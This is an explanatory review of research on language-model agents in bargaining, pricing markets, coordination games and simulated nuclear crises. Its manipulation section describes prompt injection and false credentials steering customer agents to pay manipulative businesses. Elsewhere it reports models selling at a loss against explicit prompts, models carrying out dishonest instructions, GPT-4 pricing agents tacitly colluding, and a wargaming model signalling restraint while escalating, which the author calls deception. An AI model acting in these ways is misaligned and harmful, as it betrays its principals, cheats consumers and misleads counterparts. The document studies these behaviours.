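The best models now bargain about as well as business-school students, according to *PieArena* (2026), which collected 167 human negotiation sessions for comparison. When two models bargain with each other, the result depends heavily on which models they are. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues at Yale ran 15,000 negotiations among five models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026).

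Each negotiation concerned one product. The seller had a secret minimum price, s, and the buyer had a secret maximum, b. If they agreed on a price p, the seller gained p − s and the buyer gained b − p, so together they gained b − s whatever the price. For example, if the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100, any deal gains them $40 in total. At a price of $90, the seller gets 75% of that total and the buyer gets 25%.

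Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The seller named a price first, and the negotiation could last up to ten rounds. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the products. The table shows the share of the possible gain each model got on those 400, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
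| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) reports that Yale highlighted the study in December 2026, but all five models date from 2025. The ranking is therefore out of date, though the bargaining patterns may still apply.

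As a seller, o3 typically opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then came down quickly, cutting the gap between its asking price and its minimum by an average of 55% each round. With a minimum of $60, it might ask for $182, then $115, then $85. Starting high let o3 charge more to buyers who gave in early, and it still closed 95.6% of the possible deals.

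Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it completed only 86.4% of the possible deals, the lowest rate of any buyer. It also did worse on cheap products than on expensive ones, capturing 17% of the gain from completed deals when its price limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest. o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50%.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to its high opening prices and well-judged concessions, but the tournament does not prove this, because the five models differed in many other ways. A cleaner test would have one model open high in half of its negotiations and low in the other half.

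For the remaining 200 products, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. Most models walked away almost every time. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, although their prompts explicitly forbade it. When o3 was both buyer and seller, it never sold at a loss.

### Manipulating a bargaining agent

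The sellers that accepted a loss gave in to ordinary bargaining pressure. But a language model also receives its instructions and the other side's messages as text, and does not always keep them apart. A counterpart can exploit this with an attack called prompt injection, planting an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a product description. The counterpart can also use tricks that work on people, such as inventing a rival bid, or coax the agent into revealing its principal's limit. A seller who learns that a buyer would pay $100 has little reason to accept $80.

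PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a shop that an AI agent ran in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Journalists talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

Microsoft researchers tested manipulation more systematically in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents chose among businesses' agents. Some businesses tried to attract customers with false credentials, false claims of popularity or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these attacks. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. False credentials and claims of popularity also worked on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B. The customers' agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so even an honest business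 could benefit from replying fast. Fast replies had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers.

Some safeguards do not depend on the model's judgment. Software can compare each agreed price with the principal's limit and block any deal that breaks it, which would have stopped the $900 iPhone purchase and the loss-making sales in the Yale tournament. The principal can also withhold the true limit so that the agent cannot leak it. For example, a buyer willing to pay $100 could tell the agent to offer up to $70 and ask permission to go higher. This makes delegating less convenient, and neither measure stops an agent from paying $69 for something it could have bought for $50.

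### Harm to other people

A delegate can also do harm on its principal's behalf. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a setting between accuracy and profit, which let them benefit from a lie without explicitly asking for one.

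In other experiments, people gave instructions in ordinary language to either a language model or another person. The models were far more likely than the human recipients to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding a specific prohibition to the prompt reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Someone who tells a bargaining agent to "get the best price you can" is also setting a goal without saying how to reach it, and may never find out what the agent said to the other side.

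Delegates can also harm each other's principals without being dishonest. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) put models in 1,535 high-stakes situations in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of tests first released in February 2026. They started from a catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks and had GPT-5.1 match each suitable risk to simple two-player games, write a story for each match and discard the weak stories. In one story, two rival defence ministers each choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Both countries are better off if both limit them than if neither does, but each does best by speeding up alone.

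Fifteen models played these games against copies of themselves. A choice counted as a success if it led to the highest total payoff for the two players.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player gains by betraying the other | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to make the same choice but prefer different ones | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays best, but only if both do it | 57% |
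| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% |
| Coordination | The players must make the same choice without talking | 80% |
| No conflict | Nothing, because one choice is best for everyone | 100% |

Overall, the models failed 39% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, at 87%, compared with 35% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 33% for Qwen3 30B. All of them are older than the best models of late 2026.

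The score doesn't measure effects on outsiders, such as the airline in the traveler's dilemma, so a high score shows only that a model cooperates with the other player.

Describing a situation in formal terms made the models act more selfishly. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the success rate in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models betrayed each other in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Removing the stories may also have removed reasons for restraint.

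### Changing the rules of the game

Cobben and colleagues also tested six of the models with five changes to the rules, each made by adding a passage to the prompt. The players could exchange messages, sign binding contracts, agree on penalties for breaking a contract, pay each other, or receive private recommendations from a trusted mediator. Without these changes, the six models succeeded 62% of the time. The mediator helped most, adding 31 percentage points, while contracts added only 3.

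The mediator's advantage may be partly artificial. The mediator recommended a choice to each player, so a model could succeed by following the recommendation. The prompt also described the mediator as trustworthy, whereas real rivals would have to find a mediator they both trusted.

Messages and contracts made the game of chicken more dangerous. Neither player gave way in 6% of games without them, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. A player who expects the other to swerve does best by driving straight on, so a promise to swerve gives the other player a reason to keep going. If both players reason this way and neither keeps its promise, they crash. A change that makes one kind of conflict safer can therefore make another worse, so whoever chooses a remedy has to identify the game first.

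### Training agents toward safe equilibria

Another approach is to change the agents instead of the rules. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (May 2026), propose to train a model on a score that combines its own payoff with three penalties:

score = u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx

- u is the agent's average payoff against ordinary opponents.
- e is the average advantage that a set of hostile opponents gains over the agent.
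- c measures how readily the agent joins a willing partner in harmful cooperation, such as keeping bids low in an auction.
- x is the cost to others or to the group as a whole, which the designer defines separately for each game. In negotiation, it is the share of talks that break down.

The λ values set the weight of each penalty. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they are 2.4 for e, 1.0 for c and 1.8 for x. An agent that earns 3.0 per round with e = 0.5, c = 0 and x = 0.2 scores 3.0 − 1.2 − 0.36 = 1.44. Another that earns only 2.8, but with e = 0.1, c = 0 and x = 0.1, scores 2.8 − 0.24 − 0.18 = 2.38, so training should favour the second agent.

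The method assumes that the hostile opponents used in training resemble those the agent will meet later. An agent that none of them can beat may still lose to a new one, so e = 0 is a weaker guarantee than an exploitability of 0. The method also assumes that the game has an equilibrium the model can learn, and that the designer can measure the harms and decide how much each matters. The tests covered only two-player games with a few possible actions.

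The penalties also don't discourage exploiting weaker opponents, though Arumugam and colleagues list this among the dangers they want to prevent. An agent is penalised under e for being exploited, not for exploiting others. If it takes nearly all of the gain in a negotiation with a weaker opponent, it receives no penalty under x as long as they reach a deal.

The researchers trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 4B, first on examples of expert play and then with the new score. In a negotiation over several items, training on the examples made Gemma much easier to exploit, raising e from 0.06 to 6.03. The second stage lowered e to 0.14 and left the model's payoff 81% higher than before any training. In Kuhn poker, both models reached a point where none of the hostile opponents had an advantage, but Qwen got worse with further training, and its e rose to 0.847.

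It is unclear how much the penalties contributed. The training method compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that score above average. If two attempts earn 3 and 5 and both lose 1 as a penalty, their scores become 2 and 4. The better attempt is still 1 above the average, so the penalty has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues note this problem and say they calculate e separately for each attempt. But their printed algorithm subtracts the same total penalty from every attempt, so the penalty would cancel out. Their main results compare the method with the original models and with training on examples. They don't include a comparison with training on payoffs alone, which could settle the question.

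### How hard should an agent bargain?

Bergemann and colleagues caution against "helpful and agreeable" defaults for agents in competitive settings, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded the most as a buyer and got the worst results. Cobben and colleagues' results also show that an accommodating agent can hurt its principal. In their games, the success rate fell by an average of 6 percentage points when different models played each other, and the most cooperative models suffered most of the loss.

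Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran another large competition, in which people wrote prompts for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Agents that came across as warmer got better results, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

The two findings are compatible because an agent can be friendly and still refuse to raise its offer. The Yale tournament compared whole models, so its results cannot separate the effect of a model's tone from that of its prices.

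Principals also want different things from their agents. One participant in Project Deal told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another told it that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", since the other traders were colleagues. An agent that always seeks the best price would embarrass the second participant.

Hard bargaining by agents could also favour people who can afford better models. Anthropic asks whether such advantages will reinforce existing inequalities, especially if the people who lose do not notice. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. This figure is a percentage of the price, which makes it look small beside the differences in the Yale tournament. If a buyer willing to pay up to $100 pays $91.80 instead of $90, the price rises by 2%, but the buyer's gain falls by 18%,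 from $10 to $8.20.

Depending on the two sides' limits, hard bargaining may only move money from one side to the other, or it may also leave them worse off in total. If the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100, an agent that bargains the price down from $80 to $70 moves $10 to the buyer, and the total gain is still $40. If the buyer's maximum is only $50 and its agent pushes the seller down to $45, the buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $15, so together they are $10 worse off. A developer could let an agent bargain hard in the first case and forbid it to push for a deal in the second, but the agent does not know the seller's minimum, and a seller who claims to be losing money may be bluffing.

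## When many players take advice from the same model

Advice that helps one person can hurt everyone if enough people follow it. Suppose 100 commuters choose between a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, and a side road, which takes 15 minutes plus a quarter of a minute for each driver on it. With 20 drivers on the side road, the trip takes 20 minutes, so a model that advises one more driver to take it saves that person almost 10 minutes. If all 100 drivers follow the same advice from the model, the side road takes 40 minutes, 10 more than the main road.

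The effect of a shared advisor depends on the game. These commuters need to choose differently from each other, but a shared advisor helps drivers who meet on a narrow road, because they must all keep left or all keep right.

### A provider that advises both sides

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of competing advice providers, which can be language models or anything else that instructs many clients. Each client follows one provider. Clients meet at random to play a game, and each takes one of its roles, such as buyer or seller. They do not know which provider advises the people they meet. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients.

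Shaki and colleagues prove that if every provider advises only one role, the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, so sharing a provider makes no difference. Suppose one provider advises only buyers and another only sellers. A buyer's action affects that buyer and a seller, but no other client of the buyer's provider. The provider therefore does best by recommending a best response to each buyer, which the buyer would want to play anyway. But if a provider advises both roles, some of its clients meet each other, and one client's gain may be another's loss.

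Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player betrays |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | −2, −2 | −5, 0 |
| You betray | 0, −5 | −4, −4 |

Players who choose independently all betray and get −4. Now suppose a large provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and a small provider advises the other 10%. If the small provider tells its clients to betray, the large one has these options:

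| Instruction from the large provider | Average when its clients meet each other (90%) | Average when they meet the small provider's clients (10%) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | −2 | −5 | −2.3 |
| One role cooperates and the other betrays | −2.5 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
| Everyone betrays | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The large provider does best by telling everyone to cooperate. The small provider's clients then mostly meet cooperators, so they average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 by betraying, compared with −2 by cooperating. The only equilibrium is therefore for the large provider to recommend cooperation and the small one to recommend betrayal. Everybody does better than the −4 they would get if all players betrayed, but the small provider's clients gain most.

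In other games, clients benefit from having a larger provider. When three players choose between two actions and those in the majority share a prize, the larger provider's clients earn more because they often form the majority by themselves. Shaki and colleagues also construct a ten-player game that rewards groups of exactly four. In that game, the clients of a provider with four players earn more on average than those of a provider with five players or only one.

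The results assume that clients follow their provider's instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a client of the large provider who ignored the instruction and betrayed the other player would average −0.4 instead of −2.3. Switching to the small provider would bring the same gain. If many clients did either, cooperation would collapse. Shaki and colleagues defend the assumption by citing experiments in which people followed wrong advice from AI, and they note that many clients may be simple software agents. But the Diplomacy players who received advice from Cicero rejected most of its suggested moves. The theory also assumes that providers aim for the best total result for their clients, whereas current models mostly try to give each user a good answer. Shaki and colleagues present this arrangement as a possible future and make no claim about current products.

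When the same providers face each other repeatedly, they can sustain many more outcomes. The paper proves a version of the folk theorem, a classic result about repeated games. If providers care enough about the future, they can come as close as they like to any achievable set of average payoffs in which each gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the example, full cooperation gives each provider −2, which meets this condition because the large provider can guarantee itself only −2.3 and the small one only −4. Because the others would punish a deviation, no provider can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating.

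Providers see how often clients take each action but not which provider advised them, which makes it hard to know whom to punish. In the proof, the providers take turns under review. The provider under review makes test moves at secret, random times. If another provider is cheating, it will eventually cheat during a test, and the combined change will be too large for the reviewed provider to have caused alone. That clears the reviewed provider, and the next provider's review begins. If a provider's clients depart from the plan more often than the tests can explain and it is not cleared, the others punish it.

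### Choosing alike and choosing differently

In the theory, a provider can coordinate its clients deliberately, but today's models can also produce similar choices without any plan, because copies of a model respond alike. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar models algorithmic monoculture. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured it in November 2025 with 16 models and 301 people. Each participant answered 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. One group could give any valid answer, a second tried to match an unseen partner's answer, and a third tried to give a different one.

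The agreement rate is the chance that two independent answers are the same. If a model names Paris 60% of the time and Tokyo 40%, two copies agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

| Goal | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two models, averaged over all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

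The models adjusted their answers to the goal. For example, they chose the number 1 only 5.8% of the time when any positive number would do, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. They were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. When the goal was to differ, most of them sensibly wrote that they should pick something obscure, but this fails if a copy picks the same obscure answer. Results on this task varied widely by model. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, and two copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time.

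Choosing at random would solve the problem for players who need to give different answers. With n possible answers, a player who picks evenly differs from the partner with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does, which is 96% for the 26 letters of the alphabet. Models randomise badly, as in rock-paper-scissors, but Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement between copies fell from 26% when models were simply trying to differ to 12% when the same models were asked to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random.

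Other changes involved a trade-off:

- Raising the temperature made copies agree less often under all three goals, so it helped them differ and hurt them when they had to match. Even at the highest settings, people were still better at differing.
- Giving each copy a persona based on one of the human participants made the models behave more like people, but they still differed less successfully. When different models played together, personas did not help them differ and made matching harder.
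- Pairing different models lowered agreement under every goal, as the table shows.
- Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points.

When firms' AI agents make similar choices, the firms can hire fewer able people. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, half of the applicants are able, and two firms together have enough jobs for half of all applicants. Each firm's agent judges applicants by either their CVs or their letters, which are equally informative but contain independent errors. If both agents read the same type of document, 69% of the people hired are able, compared with 73% if one reads CVs and the other reads letters.

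Two firms with identical rankings compete for the same people, so each must make offers to the top half of all applicants to fill its jobs. If their rankings differ, fewer applicants get two offers, and each firm needs to make offers to only about the top 31% of its own list. As a result, about 20 more of every 500 people hired are able. This example is a calculation and doesn't show how often real hiring tools make the same errors.

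In a market, prices can undo some of the crowding. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies whose agents chose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all favoured the same carrier, which received up to 76% of the requests. It could not carry that much, so it turned loads away and raised its price. Demand then spread to other carriers.

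Splitting the companies among the three vendors' models had no clear effect on concentration. The favourite carrier depended on which carriers were available, not on the model, so the agents were probably choosing the same carrier because it was cheap and reliable. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the companies' gains, because the agents could see which carriers were filling up.

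### How pricing agents arrive at high prices

Competing sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma. They earn more if they all charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the others. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or tell them that their competitor was a program. The agents had access to each other's past prices but could not exchange messages.

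With a cost of 1 per unit, the researchers' demand formula gives these profits per period:

| Your price | Competitor's price | Your profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (equilibrium if the firms meet only once) | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 (the price a monopolist would set for both firms) | 1.92 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 (the best way to undercut) | 1.92 | 41.0 |

A firm that undercuts its competitor gains 7.2 for one period. If the competitor responds with a price war that brings both prices down to 1.47, the firm loses 11.5 in every period of the war. A firm that expects this response has a reason to keep its price high, even if the two firms never communicate.

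The GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the equilibrium, and the wording of the prompt affected how far above. A prompt that stressed long-run profit led to profits close to a monopolist's. Another, which reminded the agent that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, led to a lower average price of 1.69. Adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken the fear of a future price war, left the average at about 1.69. A company could therefore raise its prices with prompt wording that seems harmless.

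Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written concerns about price wars affected their prices. They went back to earlier points in the games and replaced the agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount.

The agents retaliated only mildly. With the long-run-profit prompt, a 10-cent price cut by one firm was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. The expectation of a price war may therefore have done more to keep prices high than actual punishment did. But the estimate comes mostly from ordinary price changes, so it does not show how an agent would respond to a drastic cut.

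The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Its average price was 1.79 and its average profit was 27.2, about halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly profits. A seller cannot rule out this behaviour by asking the model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

Collusion can also take other forms. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the markets among themselves.

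Real competitors differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-4 with the same goal do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek models to test which differences bring prices down. They prompted patient agents to care about profits over a long period and short-sighted agents to care about immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
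|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences made high prices harder to sustain. For example, an agent that cannot see its competitor's past prices cannot tell when to retaliate. Using models of different sizes did little to prevent high prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, but three sellers charged more than two did.

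Using models from different companies also gives limited protection against collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that the tendency to collude belongs to the individual model, and that mixing models does not by itself reduce it. Only markets where every firm used a different model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

### Shared pricing advice and competition law

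US competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but it lets a firm charge a high price because it expects its rivals to do the same. If two firms' agents independently avoid a price war, the firms may have made no agreement. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein's 2020 warning that such cases could be very difficult to prosecute, because a firm may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned.

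Firms face more legal risk when they share information or knowingly rely on a common tool. The US Justice Department brought a case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues describe the case as targeting the sharing of information that helped competitors coordinate. Their experiment supports this reasoning, since limiting one agent's access to data cut the price increase from 22% to 7%. A law firm cited by Fish and colleagues warns companies not to adopt pricing software on the understanding that competitors also use it and that it will help stabilise prices.

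In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, said that companies must understand how their pricing technology works and should ask whether it helps them coordinate with competitors. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. His remarks show what prosecutors expect, but do not make it illegal for separate agents to arrive at high prices without an agreement.

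The legal difference matches a difference between the theory and the experiments. In the pricing experiments, each agent worked for one seller. A provider that advised both sellers and wanted to maximize their combined profit could simply recommend the monopoly price to each.

### Recommendations that every player wants to follow

A shared advisor can also help players without relying on obedience or the threat of punishment. A traffic light does this. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time, and each can go or wait.

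| | The other driver goes | The other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| You go | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| You wait | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a traffic light, one driver always going first is an equilibrium, but the drivers have no way to settle which one. Each driver going with probability 2/13, or about 15%, is also an equilibrium, but their average payoff is then only 0.15 each because they usually both wait and sometimes crash.

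A light that gives each driver green half the time raises each driver's average to 1.5. Neither driver has a reason to ignore the light. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, and so gets 1 for waiting and −10 for going. A driver who sees green gets 2 for going and 0 for waiting.

This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws one action for each player from a known set of joint probabilities and privately recommends it. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if, for every recommended action a and every alternative b,

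average payoff of a, given the recommendation ≥ average payoff of b, given the recommendation

Both averages assume that the other players follow their own recommendations.

Private recommendations can give players a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example based on chicken, in which a mediator raises the two players' total payoff to 10.5. These payoffs produce that total: both players get 6 if both give way and 0 if neither does, and if only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Half of the time the mediator tells both to give way, and the rest of the time it tells one of them, chosen at random, to give way and the other to go.

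A player advised to give way knows there is a two-thirds chance that the other was too. Giving way pays 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67 on average, and going pays 2/3 × 7 = 4.67, so the player gains nothing by disobeying. The best Nash equilibrium has a lower total payoff, 9.33. The scheme works because the advice is private. A player who knew that the other would give way would go and earn 7.

Such a mediator cannot produce cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, where each player is better off betraying whatever the other does. It also cannot persuade two sellers who meet only once to charge 1.92 in Fish and colleagues' market, because each would gain by undercutting the other. Shaki and colleagues' large provider achieves cooperation in a single meeting only because its clients obey instructions against their individual interests.

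A mediator that can act for the players is more powerful than one that can only advise them. It can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and betray for a player who delegates alone. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual betrayal gives each 1. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out, so delegating is a best response.

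*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested mediators of this kind with six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma. The models proposed mediators and voted on which to use. On a scale where 0 means everyone betrays and 1 means everyone cooperates, their average payoff rose from 0.07 without help to 0.70 with a mediator, and to 0.80 with contracts that let players pay each other for particular actions. Without such help, all the newer models betrayed consistently, so the improvement did not come from a general willingness to cooperate.

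### What a language model would need to act as a mediator

To work like a traffic light, a language model would first need a way to identify that two drivers are asking about the same encounter, but it usually answers each in a separate conversation. Copies of the same model are also likely to give both drivers the same answer, and if that answer is "go", they crash. Ordinary software could instead pick one driver at random, tell that driver to go and tell the other to stop, leaving the language model to describe the situation and explain the advice.

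The mediator also needs to know what each player wants to check that they would follow its recommendations. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) prove that a mediator can learn this by offering payments and watching what the players do. Halving the error in its estimates takes about four times as many observations, ignoring smaller factors. The mediator can then steer the players toward the correlated equilibrium it prefers, while its average payment per round shrinks toward zero.

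However, the proof's limit on the average payment falls slowly, and halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that players learn well from experience and that the mediator keeps its promises about payments. A language model advising on a single negotiation would have no record of earlier rounds to learn from, and users who describe their own interests may exaggerate to get better recommendations.

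Finally, the players must trust that the mediator draws its recommendations as announced, keeps them private and does not secretly favour one side. Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator has its own goals, so even advice that every player wants to follow may serve the mediator more than the players. People outside the game can also lose, as customers would if a mediator helped competing shops keep prices high.

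## Escalation in simulated military crises

Bad advice in a military crisis could start a war. Nobody can safely test models on real crises, so researchers use wargames, which are simulated conflicts with written rules. Most of these studies look for escalation, in which a country answers its rival with stronger and stronger measures.

### Military use and human control

Armed forces already use language models, although public reports rarely show which decisions the models influence. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) reports that the US Army and Marine Corps had adopted them to help with battle planning. By July 2026, the Pentagon's generative AI portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). In August, the Pentagon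 approved ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). It also uses AI for classified work, which it planned to move from Anthropic's models to other companies' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which is only suspected of having such weapons. A leader can keep this control and still depend on a model to assess a threat or list possible responses. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera,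 Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that people may come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice.

A model that plays a head of state chooses the country's moves directly, while one that helps a staff officer only drafts material for other people to review. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, give the example of an officer who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. In some of the simulations described below, the model governed a country, and in others it advised a president or a government, but none tested it as a staff officer's assistant.

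### Models that govern a country

In January 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 described the consequences. All five models tested escalated at times, often suddenly. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

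Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer contests in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads, the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgment.
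2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and shifted territory toward the side that had chosen the more forceful one.

A nuclear-level action also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

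The actions formed a 30-step escalation ladder, adapted from one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. It had eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting position, 11 diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten nuclear ones. The models received the descriptions of the steps but not their numbers.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −5 | Make a symbolic concession |
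| 0 | Return all forces to their starting positions |
| 100 | Fight an all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Launch several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities with nuclear attack |
| 950 | Prepare that attack and give a last warning |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

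Payne used seven scenarios, counting two versions of the power transition.

| Scenario | What the leaders were told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Allies will defect if you look weak | None |
| Power transition (two versions) | A rising power is challenging a declining one | None |
| Resource race | Whoever holds more territory at the end gets all the minerals | 15 turns |
| First strike | The opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack | 15 turns |
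| Regime survival | The opponent wants to overthrow your government | 20 turns |
| Standoff | Both sides have nuclear forces around a vital territory | 12 turns |

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of the games, and 850 or higher in 76%. Attacks on population centres happened three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when accidents escalated less severe actions chosen by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

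GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of the highest step it reached in each game was 900 with a deadline and 175 without one. It reached step 450 in all eight games with a deadline and in one of the six without. The table gives each model's wins against the other two.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
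| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's signals matched its actions 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. At low levels of conflict, Claude's matched 84% of the time, but when it chose actions between 200 and 500, 70% of them were more escalatory than it had signalled. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception that exploited earlier trust. The paper is inconsistent about when the opponent sees a signal. One appendix describes signals as a way to communicate before both sides act, but another states that the opponent sees them only on the next turn. If so, a false signal could not mislead the opponent about the current move, though it could shape later expectations.

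The rules make some of this escalation unsurprising. If one side chooses 100, the other gains territory by choosing 450 and loses it by offering a concession. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths do not affect who wins. The prompts also pushed the models toward nuclear weapons. The first-strike scenario stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival scenario told leaders to consider all options.

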